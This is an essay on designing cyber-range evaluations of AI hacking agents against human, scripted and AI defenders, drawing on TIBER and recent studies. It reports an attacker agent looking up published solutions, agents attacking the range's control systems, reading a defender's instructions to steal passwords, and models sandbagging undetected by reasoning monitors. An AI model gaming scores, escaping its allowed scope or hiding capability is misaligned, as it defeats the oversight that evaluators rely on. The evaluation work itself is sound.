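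Multiplying the chance of getting in by the chance of success once inside gives 3/10 × 4/7, or about 17%, but this assumes that an agent given access by a white card is in the same position as one that broke in. It may be better off, because it arrives with a clean login, or worse off, because the defenders have just spent six hours fighting it. Starting some runs, chosen at random, inside the network avoids the second problem. An evaluator who cares mainly about stolen logins should do this instead of waiting for break-ins to fail.

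The record of each white card should include the time, the access granted and the reason. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires testers to list leg-ups alongside the targets they reached and those they did not. The detection clock should restart when the agent gets its access. OPTEVFOR also considers what the testers white-carded when it rates a flaw's severity. An attack that depends on a white card for a closely guarded administrator account should worry the owner less than one that needs only an intern's password.

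### Attacking first, as European banks do

TIBER stands for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming. EU law requires some financial firms to undergo threat-led tests of this kind, and a TIBER test can meet that requirement. The ECB's guide for banks (2025) cites the regulation that sets the criteria. The order of a TIBER test is nearly the reverse of the department's.

| | Defense Department | TIBER |
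|---|---|---|
| Starts with | Open search for weaknesses, with staff helping | Covert attack lasting at least 12 weeks |
| In between | Repairs, if the programme makes them | Defenders learn of the test, and both sides write reports |
| Ends with | Attack against live defenders | Replay of the attack and a joint exercise, within 10 weeks of the attack's end |
| Repairs | Mostly before the attack | Mostly after the joint work |

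During the attack, only a small control team inside the bank and the outside parties running the test know about it. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders go through each step together and discuss what the attackers could have achieved with more time. They then try situations the attack did not cover. If the defenders discover the test early, the control team may use a cover story or pause the attack. The attackers and defenders work together during the attack phase only as a last resort.

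Each order suits the question behind it. The department wants to know whether a unit can do its job with a system after someone has had a chance to fix its known flaws, so it looks for the flaws first. A bank wants to know whether its staff would notice an intruder on an ordinary working day. It can test this only once, because staff who know about the test can't be surprised by it.

TIBER involves more cooperation than the order of its stages suggests. Before attacking, the testers receive a report on the bank's likely enemies and what those enemies could find out about it, and the bank may add inside information. In the covert stage, the attackers therefore have this information, while the defenders haven't been told about the test. In the four-cell design, this stage comes closest to the cell where the attackers get help and the target is defended.

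When testing an AI agent, the order of the stages matters mainly because human defenders remember earlier runs, whereas the evaluator can reset the agent and the network. If different people defend in each stage and the detection rules stay fixed, both orders should give about the same success rates. The choice then depends on cost and on what the evaluator learns along the way.

The cooperative stage should usually come first when the evaluator wants to know whether an agent can carry out an attack at all. It exposes faults in the range before anyone pays for defenders, and its transcripts show where agents tend to get stuck, which helps the evaluator plan white cards.

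The adversarial stage should come first when an evaluator wants to know how a particular organisation's defenders would cope with an unfamiliar AI agent and only one team is available. A hospital with four security analysts can't supply fresh people for a second stage. It would learn most by facing the agent unprepared, then going through the logs with the evaluators, as the banks do. But a mistake in the range could waste the only chance to test the analysts unprepared. Some undefended runs beforehand, kept secret from the analysts, would reduce this risk.

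### Measuring the effect of order

An evaluator who suspects that the order of the stages matters can measure its effect with a crossover design, which medical researchers use to give each patient two treatments in random order. Here the defending teams take the place of the patients. A randomly chosen half watch the agent in detect-only monitoring and then defend against it, while the other half defend first and watch afterwards. Each team moves to a new sealed variant between stages, and the agent starts fresh every time.

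| Teams (invented numbers) | Agent's successes while they watched | Agent's successes while they defended |
|---|---|---|
| Watched first | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Defended first | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

With defenders present, the agent had six fewer successes against the teams that had watched it first and four fewer against the teams that had not. The average, five, is the usual crossover estimate of the defenders' effect. The agent succeeded 3 times against defenders who had watched it first and 5 times against those who had not, and this difference is the effect of order. If the difference is real, watching the agent first made the defenders better at stopping it, and the department's order would understate the threat from an agent they had never seen.

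The design can't show whether the teams that had watched the agent defended better because they had learned its habits or because they had more practice with the monitoring tools. Evaluators could find out by adding a group that watches a different agent first. If that group defends as well as the teams that watched the tested agent, practice explains the gain, and evaluators need not worry so much about rehearsal.

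These numbers are too small to show whether order matters, since a gap between 3 and 5 out of 10 would arise by chance about two times in three even if order had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 50%, an evaluator would need about 93 defended runs in each group. That estimate is optimistic, because ten runs against one team provide less information than ten runs against ten teams. This many runs would be very expensive with human defenders. The evaluator could afford them with AI defenders that keep their memory from one stage to the next, but the result might not hold for people. An evaluator with few human teams would do better to compare how long each takes to make its first correct response, since a time provides more information than a success or a failure.

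## Running the adversarial stage against live defenders

Once the network, the agent's version and the white-card rules are fixed, the evaluator must choose people, scripts or AI agents as defenders. The evaluator must also decide what the defenders know, how long they have to prepare, what to tell the attacking agent and how long a run lasts. Somebody must check that the network keeps doing its work, because defenders can most easily keep an intruder out of a server by switching it off.

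### Human, scripted or AI defenders

Most safety claims about defended networks are claims about human analysts, but it is hard to keep analysts on duty for as long as an AI agent may need. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. Twelve runs of that length would take about 185 hours, or 23 eight-hour shifts for every seat in the security operations centre. Twelve runs at GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours would take 64 shifts per seat.

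A scripted defender is a program with fixed rules, such as blocking an address after a set number of failed logins. It applies the same rules in every run, so a difference between two agents' results can't come from the defender performing better in one run than another. But it can't investigate anything the rules don't cover, and an agent that works out the rules can avoid triggering them.

An AI defender is a language model that reads the alerts and has permission to change the network. The evaluator can wipe its memory and run it at night. On the small networks in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI defenders cost between $1.31 and $63 a session. But their behaviour varies from run to run, and they make some mistakes that a human administrator would notice at once.

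| | Human analysts | Scripted defender | AI defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of victim it represents | An organisation with a staffed security team | An organisation with automatic tools and nobody watching | An organisation that lets a model run its defence |
| Repeating a run | Needs new people or a new network | Easy, with the same rules each time | Easy, but the response varies |
| Main cost | Staff time | Setting up the rules | Model usage, which grows with how often it checks the network |
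| Likely distortion | Unusual alertness, because they suspect a test | Blindness to anything outside the rules | Drastic changes that also stop legitimate users |

It seems best to leave the scripted defences on in every defended run, since most real networks have some, and to use AI defenders for most of these runs. A human team can then defend in a few. If the human team takes much longer than the AI defenders to make its first correct response, the evaluator should not present the AI-defended results as a forecast of results against human teams.

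### AI defenders on four networks

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of whom work at the Spanish company Alias Robotics, first checked their attacker's ability on two commercial training labs with no defenders. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the smaller lab in 77 minutes. In the larger one, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 14 of the 27 flags, which are files planted on the target to prove that the attacker got there. Another run seemed to reach 19 flags, but the agent had looked up published solutions, so the researchers accepted only 14.

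Opus 4.6 was then the attacker in every defended run. It was given a starting point and had to discover the rest, so the study fills the two cells of the four-cell design in which the attacker gets no help. The defenders ran on Opus 4.6 or on alias2-mini, a smaller model that Alias Robotics offers to customers who can't send their data to the cloud.

On two small networks, the researchers tried placing one defender on a single machine, one on every machine, and one with administrator access to all the machines. Each run lasted an hour. The results with Opus 4.6 defending were:

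| Network | Defence | Flags captured | Published "defence success" | Fall from the undefended result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 | | |
| 6 machines | One web server | 4 of 6 | 33% | 33% |
| 6 machines | Every machine, or one defender with access to all | 0 of 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 | | |
| 30 machines | One web server | 18 of 30 | 40% | 10% |
| 30 machines | One database | 20 of 30 | 33% | 0% |
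| 30 machines | One employee's computer | 21 of 30 | 30% | −5% |
| 30 machines | Every machine, or one defender with access to all | 0 of 30 | 100% | 100% |

The published score is the share of all flags that the attacker didn't capture. On the larger network, the undefended attacker never reached ten of the flags, so a defender who did nothing would score 33%. The defender on the employee's computer scored 30%, even though the attacker captured one more flag than it had without any defence. The last column avoids crediting defenders for flags the attacker would have missed anyway by comparing each result with the undefended run. Evaluators should report this comparison.

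Even the 10% overstates the defenders' success, because both saved flags came from an accidental outage. The defender on the web server had set the firewall to refuse all traffic and locked itself out. This also cut the attacker off from the server and from one employee's computer it would have reached through that server.

The study ran a harder test on two networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that builds exercises for military and government clients. One network imitates a technology company. The other is a military intelligence exercise that links a healthcare provider and a government agency. In this test, the researchers counted the machines that the attacker fully controlled.

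| Network | Defender | Length of run | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None, first session | 5h04 | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | None, second session | 4h11 | 11 of 13 |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 12h09 | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4h45 | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None, several sessions | About 48 hours in total | All 15, plus one extra |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6h53 | 0 of 15 |
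| Military | alias2-mini | 4h39 | 0 of 15 |

On the enterprise network, the Opus 4.6 defender changed the passwords across the company's domain, the central system of accounts, and blocked the address that 6,192 password guesses came from. But it left the default passwords on the monitoring tools. The attacker logged in to those tools and found a record of the defender's commands, which included one of the new administrator passwords. With that password, the attacker could take over the domain.

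On the military network, the same model used its preparation time to remove malware left over from an earlier simulated intrusion and to tighten two firewalls. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get back in and never took over a machine.

The alias2-mini defender also held the military network, but its own actions apparently didn't help. Strong passwords and automatic limits on login attempts, which were already in place, kept the attacker out. The defender put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched a part of the network that the attacker never reached. A scripted defence would probably have done as well.

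### How much the defenders achieved

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that AI defenders cut attacker success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% comes from the enterprise run with Opus 4.6, in which the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11. The range excludes the weaker arrangements. With a single defender on the six-machine network, the attacker still captured 67% of the flags. With alias2-mini defending the enterprise network, the attacker took as many machines as it had with no defender.

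Most conditions in the published results also have only one run. After one failed attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for the attacker's success rate is 0% to 97.5%, so a single defended run with no machines lost is compatible with an attacker that usually wins. The researchers acknowledge that results vary between runs and need statistical evaluation.

Chance could plausibly explain the enterprise result in particular. The attacker took 6 machines with Opus 4.6 defending, but it also took only 6 in its first session with no defender, when crashing workstations hindered it. The comparison figure of 11 comes from the better of two undefended sessions. Comparing the best undefended run with a single defended one tends to exaggerate the defender's effect.

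The threefold delay, from 4h11 to 12h09, depends on what counts as winning. The 12h09 figure is the duration of the whole defended run, but according to the paper, the attacker copied the domain's password data at about hour 4.5. An intruder with that data can impersonate almost anyone in the company, so by this measure the defender may have delayed the attacker by only about twenty minutes. Evaluators can avoid the ambiguity by naming the goal in advance and logging when the agent reaches it.

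The attacker's software may also cause part of the delay. In sessions of more than eight hours, the record of the agent's work grew too long for the model to hold, so the software compressed it. The agent then lost passwords it had found and searched the same machines again. A defender who delays an agent past that point benefits from this memory loss, but better software would remove that advantage.

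### Twenty more runs

A follow-up, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), adds some of the missing repetition. Opus 4.6 attacked the same two types of network while imitating five known hacking groups, three linked to Russia, one to China and one to North Korea. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini. The study reports 20 experiments, enough for one run of each combination of group, network and defender.

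The attacker broke into the enterprise network in all ten of its runs, taking between 2 and 12 machines. It failed or reached a stalemate in all ten runs on the military network. This pattern held across groups and defenders. If each set of ten were a fair sample, the exact 95% intervals for the attacker's success rate would be 69% to 100% on the enterprise network and 0% to 31% on the military one.

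The enterprise network results alone would suggest that AI defenders can't stop Opus 4.6, and the military network results alone would suggest that they always do. An adversarial stage therefore needs at least two or three networks of different difficulty. Ten runs spread over several networks would be more useful than ten on one.

Every experiment had an active defender, so the results don't show how much the defenders contributed. Balassone and colleagues designed the experiments this way to study how visible the attackers were. But without an undefended run of the same length, the military result could be due to the network layout, the defenders or the time limit.

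In 8 of the 10 enterprise runs, the attacker took over the defenders' tool for managing computers and used it to send commands to the machines. None of the hacking-group profiles contained an instruction to do this. Adding defenders to a range usually adds powerful software that can reach every machine, so the network can become easier to capture if that software is badly secured. The evaluator should treat the monitoring tools as part of the network under attack and record whether the defenders secured them.

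The Defense Department has its red teams imitate a particular enemy, and the study offers some evidence on whether an AI agent can do the same. Between 55% and 80% of the techniques the agent used on the enterprise network matched the documented habits of the group it was imitating. The outcome was the same whichever of the five groups it imitated, so an evaluator who wants the agent's best performance has little reason to restrict it to one group's habits.

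### What the defenders know and how long they prepare

In both studies, the defender on the large networks started 30 minutes before the attacker. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* it also had a map, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring tools. Real defenders have most of this, but they don't usually know that an attack will begin in half an hour. On the small networks, the defender was told in its instructions that the attacker would start soon.

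The defenders spent the head start repairing the network. On the smaller networks, each defender took 3 to 15 minutes to tighten the settings on its machines, while the attacker had needed 22 to 29 minutes to capture its first flag when there were no defenders. By the time the attacker was ready to do damage, the defenders had fixed most of the weaknesses it needed. These repairs are useful, but they resemble the ones the Defense Department schedules between its two assessments, and they don't show whether defenders can catch an intruder who is already inside.

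An evaluator can separate repair from response with three sets of runs on the same network:

- nobody defends, and the network stays as built
- the defender prepares the network for 30 minutes and then leaves
- the defender prepares the network and stays

If the agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs without preparation or live defence, 4 of 10 with preparation alone, and 3 of 10 with both (invented numbers), then preparation prevented five successes and live defence prevented one more. In that case, the organisation would gain far more from fixing its settings than from watching its alerts. The runs with preparation alone need no analysts during the attack, so they cost little to add.

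When the claim concerns detection and response, the simplest choice is to bar the defenders from changing settings until their first alert. They can study the map and the tools in advance, as any team could, but the weaknesses stay open until that alert. Human defenders should know only that an attack will come sometime within a period of several days. For AI defenders, the evaluator can mix in runs with no attack. An AI defender that expects an intruder every time may treat ordinary logins as hostile, and the evaluator could see this only in runs with no attack.

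### What the agent knows about the defenders

The attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* had long instructions to be patient and avoid notice, but its scans and password guesses still set off thousands of alerts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that their results probably overstate how well defenders detect attackers, and leave open whether instructions alone can make an agent stealthy.

The instructions told the agent to go quiet for two or three days if it believed defenders had seen it, but no defended run lasted more than about half a day. An agent that obeyed would have scored nothing, and one that ignored the advice was easier to detect. The evaluator should therefore give the agent a compatible deadline and style of attack, and tell it the consequences of being detected.

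As in the cooperative stage, the evaluator can warn the agent that defenders are watching in a randomly chosen half of the runs. If the warned agents succeed more often, the success rate without the warning understates what a careful attacker could do. If they succeed less often, caution is lowering their success rate, and the evaluator should report the higher rate, from the unwarned runs, as the more worrying one.

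The rules about what the agent may attack matter more once defenders are blocking it. When the defenders shut the attacker out of its targets, it attacked the systems that ran the range, including the defender's own machine, and the researchers had to forbid this explicitly. In one run, the attacker shared a host with the defender, read the defender's instructions, and used the administrator passwords in them to get around the defences. The researchers then moved the two onto separate machines.

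The evaluator should use technical means to put the range's control systems out of reach, since the July incident at the AI Security Institute showed that a persistent agent will use a route left open to it. It is less clear whether the AI defender's instructions should also be off limits. If companies start using AI defenders, real attackers will try to read or manipulate those instructions, and banning such attacks from the test would hide a real weakness. An evaluator who wants to include them can give the defender a realistic machine inside the network, with ordinary access controls, and report successful attacks on the defender separately.

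### How long a run lasts

A time limit favours the defenders, because delaying an attacker until time runs out looks the same as stopping it. With one Opus 4.6 defender on the six-machine network, the attacker captured its first flag after 53 minutes instead of 29. The run ended at 60 minutes with four flags captured, so nobody can tell whether the attacker would have captured the other two in a second hour.

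The difference is larger on the military network. The undefended attacker needed about 48 hours, while the researchers ended the defended runs after 6h53 and 4h39 because the attacker was making no progress. Even without defenders, though, the attacker held only three machines, all firewalls, after 4h10 of its first session. The fair comparison at that point is roughly three machines against none, which still favours the defended network, but by much less than sixteen against none.

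Lack of progress is also a poor reason to stop a run, because an attack can look stuck for hours shortly before it succeeds. Balassone and colleagues limited their runs to about six hours, including the head start, and argue that extra time would have changed nothing because the attackers on the military network were repeating the same scans. But when the attacker faced no defenders on this kind of network, it once held only three machines after a session of more than ten hours. It later cracked a shared administrator password, which opened six machines at once, and went on to take the whole network.

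A better rule is to give defended and undefended runs the same time limit, perhaps twice the longest successful run in the cooperative stage. For GPT-6.2 Astra on a network like Zero Energy, this would be well over 30 hours, since half its runs took more than 15.4 hours. AI defenders can work that long, though each must save its notes outside the model's working memory or it will start to lose information too. With human defenders, the evaluator may have to settle for one or two complete runs, with proper handovers between shifts. Handovers are worth including because an attacker who arrives just before one may have an easier time.

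Some runs will still reach the time limit. The evaluator should report them as "no success within 36 hours", for example, and show how many undefended runs had succeeded by then. It also helps to log pauses, because in long sessions the attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* sometimes stopped and waited for an operator to tell it to continue. If the operator is asleep, a pause can add several hours of delay that the defence didn't cause.

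### Keeping the network in service

On the 30-machine network, the defenders that held the attacker to zero flags did so by closing the firewalls. The paper describes every server as unreachable. The defenders had been told to keep the services running, but the study doesn't measure whether they did. For a company, losing access to its website, mail and files would be a failure even if no intruder got in.

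The Defense Department's adversarial assessment would expose a defence that relies on closing the server. Its testers measure how far a unit's mission performance falls, and it falls whether an attacker or a defender closes the server. The testers also log every defensive action and its time, so they can find out who caused the loss.

An evaluator can copy this cheaply with scripted users. Every few minutes, each one logs in, opens a shared file and sends an email, and the range records whether each action worked. Before the test, the evaluator and somebody who runs a similar network agree on the lowest acceptable level of service. A run counts as a successful defence only if the agent failed and the service stayed at or above that level.

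| Defender (invented numbers) | Runs in which the agent failed | Average share of user actions that worked | Runs in which the agent failed and at least 95% of user actions worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes every firewall at the start | 10 of 10 | 8% | 0 of 10 |
| Isolates one machine at a time | 7 of 10 | 97% | 6 of 10 |

The first defender has the better security record but would be useless to almost any organisation. The limit should vary between organisations. Disconnecting a server for an hour is often the right response to an intrusion, and a museum can tolerate more of this than a hospital ward can. Publishing the attack result alongside the service level lets readers apply a different limit.

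Runs with no attacker are also useful here for measuring how much the defender disrupts normal service. If 6% of user actions fail when the defender is on duty and nobody is attacking, and 1% fail with no defender, the defender's caution causes about 5% of user actions to fail. The organisation would have these extra failures all year, even if no attack ever came.

Contests between AI agents suggest that operational constraints change who wins, since the defending agents in *Cybersecurity AI* lost their advantage under them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that study, summarise it as finding no statistically significant difference between attack and defence. They moved to larger ranges because such contests take place on simple networks. Hack The Box, the company that hosted the contests, has since closed the platform, so other researchers can't repeat them. An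 evaluator who relies on a commercial service for the adversarial stage risks the same problem.

### Checking the replay estimate

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports detection times and actual outcomes for four defended runs, which allows a rough check of the replay estimate. The table shows the simplest version of the estimate, with a response delay of one hour.

| Network and defender | First detection | Undefended attacker's time | Estimate | Machines actually lost |
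|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise, Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | 4h11 | Attack stopped | 6 |
| Enterprise, alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | 4h11 | Attack stopped | 11 |
| Military, Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | About 48 hours | Attack stopped | 0 |
| Military, alias2-mini | Never | About 48 hours | Attack succeeds | 0 |

The estimate is right in one of the four cases. The last row is the least fair comparison because the defended run ended after 4 hours 39 minutes, before the undefended attacker would have finished. The detection times also come from defenders who were free to act, whereas a real replay estimate would use records in which nobody acted.

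The enterprise rows are more serious because both estimates make the network look safer than it was. The alias2-mini defender detected suspicious activity about six times sooner than Opus 4.6 but lost nearly twice as many machines. In the alias2-mini run, the attacker copied the domain's password data at 1h44, about 84 minutes after the detection, which was enough time for a good response. The defender blocked one part of the network on two machines, changed no passwords, and launched 66 agents that mostly did work unrelated to the attack. By the time it locked itself out in the fourth hour, the attacker already controlled the domain.

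This defender may not even have seen the attacker. According to the study's table of defensive actions, the defender's early block stopped connections from the monitoring software on other machines. Someone with only the log would have seen a quick alert followed by a quick block, and would probably have recorded a success.

The stricter version of the estimate, which counts only correct responses, would fix the alias2-mini row, because no qualified judge would accept that response as enough. It might not fix the Opus 4.6 row, where changing the passwords and blocking the attacker's address both look like sensible decisions. That defence failed because the attacker read one of the new passwords in the defenders' own logs. A replay of an undefended attack doesn't include that step, since no defender had changed a password for the attacker to find.

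The adversarial stage can therefore measure the error in the replay estimate. Before the first defended run, the evaluator should write down how many successes the estimate predicts against these defenders, then compare that number with the result. If the estimate predicted 3 successes in 10 and the agent achieved 6, the transcripts of the successful runs will show whether the defenders responded badly or the agent recovered from a good response. Better training could improve bad responses, but an agent that recovers from good ones is a stronger attacker than the cooperative stage suggested.

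### Defended ranges at the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute has known about this gap since at least February 2025, when Ghanem named the poor representation of defensive monitoring as one of the limits of traditional hacking challenges and described the institute's work on ranges that include defensive tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the institute, in its April 2026 evaluation of Mythos Preview, still called its ranges easier targets than real networks because they lacked active defenders and defensive tooling. The institute repeated the point in July in a comparison of open and closed models, adding that agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

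Zero Energy's automated protection closed part of the gap, but the range has no live defenders. No post on the AI Security Institute's blog up to late October 2026 announces a range with them. In its December post on Zero Energy, the institute says it expects to test models from other developers.

One practical reason to add defenders soon is that models can solve a range earlier than expected. Two models solved Zero Energy the first time the institute tested them. Constantin reports that Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AI defenders could make an existing range harder within days. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will stay difficult as models improve, because the same progress strengthens attackers and defenders.

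Upgrading the defenders as attackers improve would keep a range from filling up with perfect scores, but it would also make the scores harder to interpret. Agents may succeed in 4 runs out of 10 both this year and next while becoming far more dangerous to every network whose defence hasn't changed. An evaluator who uses AI defenders should therefore keep one frozen version, with the same model, instructions and tools, and run every new agent against it to measure how much attackers have improved. The evaluator can also run agents against the newest defender to see whether an organisation that keeps up with the technology can still stop them. Because a developer can withdraw an old model at any time, the evaluator should hold the frozen defender's weights.

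## Combining the two results

The two stages produce one success rate for undefended runs and another for defended runs, and someone has to use them to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. Averaging the rates would mix results for different victims. Multiplying them would understate the agent's chance against defenders, because every defended run already includes the whole attack. If an agent succeeds in 50% of undefended runs and 20% of defended ones, its chance against those defenders is 20%, not 10%.

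### What each pair of results supports

The evaluator should define "low" and "high" success rates before the first run, and apply the definitions to the ends of the 95% confidence interval instead of the observed rate. If "low" means below 10%, ten failures in ten runs are not enough to call the rate low, because the interval extends to 31%.

| Undefended runs | Defended runs | What the evaluator may conclude | What to do next |
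|---|---|---|---|
| Low, after a thorough effort to help the agent | Not needed | The agent is unlikely to complete this attack within this budget | Stop, and test again when the model or the tools improve |
| Low, after a weak effort | Not useful yet | Nothing about the most the agent can do | Improve the set-up and repeat the cooperative stage |
| High | Low | The agent threatens networks that nobody watches; defenders like these stop most single attempts | Report both rates and add safeguards |
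| High | High | Defenders of this quality are not enough | Add the strictest safeguards, warn defenders, and test against better ones |
| Near 100% for every model | Differs between models | Only defended runs, time and cost can rank the models | Spend most of the remaining runs on the adversarial stage |
| Low | High | Something is wrong with the range or the defence | Find the fault before reporting anything |

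A mistaken "low" result does the most harm, because testing stops there. The risk is growing as models get better at hiding what they can do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when testers told the model to underperform, it could do so without being detected. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of such cases on one benchmark and none on another. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they are not evidence that it hides its abilities unprompted. But an evaluator can no longer rely on the transcript to show that a failing model was trying. If a new model does worse than its predecessor on the same range, the evaluator should look for a reason before accepting the result.

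Refusals can also produce a false "low". An evaluator who can't get the safeguards removed could count every refusal as a success, as OpenAI does in its biology tests to get a cautious upper estimate. On one set of 60 questions, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%. If the agent still scores low after this adjustment, refusals don't explain the result.

When every model gets full marks, harder undefended tests help for a while. OpenAI retired two of its older hacking tests for this reason, and GPT-6 Astra then scored 100% on one of the replacements, ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Irregular's results suggest that tasks about evading security measures may leave models more room to improve. Astra succeeded in 100% of Irregular's simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 94%, but they scored 52% and 51% on the evasion tasks.

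Ranking models by their runs against live defenders may take more runs than evaluators expect. If one model beats the defenders in 2 of 10 runs and another in 7 of 10 (invented numbers), Fisher's exact test gives a 0.07 probability of a gap at least that large between equally good models. Twenty runs per model would be a safer minimum.

An agent could do better with defenders present than without them if it took over their tools, as attackers often did in *Synthetic APTs*.

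### An invented example

Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 of 10 undefended runs and 2 of 10 defended runs. It has the same information in both, so only the defenders differ. (All the success rates in this example are invented.)

The exact 95% interval for the agent's success rate is 69% to 100% without defenders and about 3% to 56% with them. If the defenders made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand tests, so the evaluator can report that these defenders made the agent much less successful. It would not be fair to say that they removed 80% of the danger, because the success rate with defenders could be above one half and an attacker may try more than once.

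If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2 and n = 5, this is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

| Attempts | If the true rate is 3% (lower end) | If it is 20% (observed) | If it is 56% (upper end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 20% | 56% |
| 5 | 12% | 67% | 98% |
| 20 | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

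The ten defended runs are therefore compatible with both a 12% and a 98% chance of a break-in after five attempts. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, an attacker who made fourteen attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attackers can afford repeated attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median price of $168. At a 20% success rate, an attacker needs five attempts on average, which cost $840 at that price. The Decoder priced DeepSeek V4 Pro's undefended runs at $1.19, so even a 1% success rate would mean about $119 per success, though a model that cheap might not succeed at all. Defended runs would probably cost somewhat more, because defenders tend to slow the attacker down.

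### Why attempts may not be independent

Defenders who have stopped one attack usually change passwords, close the route it took and watch more closely, which makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. But an agent that keeps notes from a failed attempt starts the next one with information about part of the network, and it may have left behind an account that nobody found.

Networks also differ in ways that persist across attempts. Suppose the agent always beats the defenders on one network in five and never on the other four. Its average success rate is 20%, and the chance that at least one of five attempts on the same network succeeds is also 20%, because all five have the same outcome. If the agent instead has a 40% chance on half the networks and no chance on the rest, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 46%. If these persistent differences are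 the only reason attempts on the same network have similar outcomes, that chance is at most 67% at an average success rate of 20%.

The all-or-nothing results in *Synthetic APTs* suggest that successes cluster by network rather than occurring independently. Two runs on each of five networks would at least show whether they cluster this way.

An attacker who spreads five attempts over five organisations comes closer to the 67% figure, because the defenders don't usually share what they learn with each other within a day or two. A criminal gang may not care which of the five it breaks into.

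### Attackers choose their victims

The defended rate applies only when the agent meets defenders. Let u be the undefended success rate, d the defended one, and w the share of attempts that meet no defenders. The overall success rate is then:

w × u + (1 − w) × d

With the invented rates, u = 1 and d = 0.2, so the formula becomes 0.2 + 0.8w.

| Share of attempts that meet no defenders | Overall success (d = 20%) | Overall success if defenders always win |
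|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 10% | 28% | 10% |
| 30% | 44% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows how much a good defended result can offset a high ceiling. Even perfect defenders can't bring the overall rate below w × u, because they protect only their own systems.

The value of w depends on what the attacker wants. If 10% of organisations have nobody watching their networks, a gang that wants money from anyone can look for those and push w towards 100%. A spy service that wants documents from one particular ministry has to face that ministry's defenders, so w is zero and the defended rate applies.

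A developer may therefore use a low defended rate to support a claim about a specific kind of target, such as large banks, if the test defenders were no better than the ones those targets employ. The claim should use the upper end of the interval, 56% in the example, and come from runs in which the agent had good information about the network. The same result does not support a claim that the model is safe to release without safeguards, because the developer can't stop attackers from choosing targets with weaker defenses.

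OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Breaking into an undefended dental practice comes nowhere near that, and targets where a break-in could do that much harm are more likely to have defenders. This is a reasonable argument for focusing on the defended result, but many small break-ins can add up. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how to treat help that accumulates across many novice attackers, as opposed to help that lets one attacker do something very large. Until developers settle that question, a defended result against bank-grade analysts covers only part of the risk.

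A developer can also try to lower w by helping potential victims defend themselves. Gooding reports that OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidise access to Daybreak, its programme for defensive security work, with priority for groups such as utilities, local governments and community banks. This could reduce the number of easy targets, but an evaluator should count that reduction only after measuring how well subsidised organisations defend themselves.

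### Should the ceiling alone trigger safeguards?

People who want to decide on the capability ceiling alone point out that defences vary and that help for the agent keeps improving. A low success rate against defenders reflects one set of defenders, one version of the agent's software and one budget. The AI Security Institute expected Mythos Preview's range scores to keep rising with budgets larger than any it tried. The institute also found that the gap between the best closed models and models whose weights anyone can download was narrower than the 6 to 10 months it had found in 2025. An ability that a closed model has today may therefore be available without any safeguards next year, although the institute warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps.

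Opponents of the safeguards can also cite the spread of open models. If attackers will have the same ability within a year, restricting the closed model gains only that year and slows down defenders who would use the model to repair their systems. But defenders with early access can use the year to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a comparable tool, so the objection is a better argument for giving defenders access than for dropping the safeguards.

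The opposing case is that undefended scores overstate the danger and lead to needless restriction. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* cites the 0% to 55% range from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* and dismisses much of the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos as noise. But the company sells defensive AI, and the range comes from very few runs. Irregular's evasion results are better evidence for this view, because they suggest that agents can get much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses while hardly improving at evasion.

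Restricting a model has drawbacks. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. According to Gooding, the model at launch refused to write proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a weakness is real. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the framework argued that cyber misuse has relatively low stakes when a company runs the model on its own servers, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light first and the company can then withdraw the model.

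That last argument fails for open weights, which nobody can withdraw. It also relies on the developer noticing the misuse in time. A score measured without defenders doesn't overstate the danger to organisations that have none, and a sensible criminal would target those organisations.

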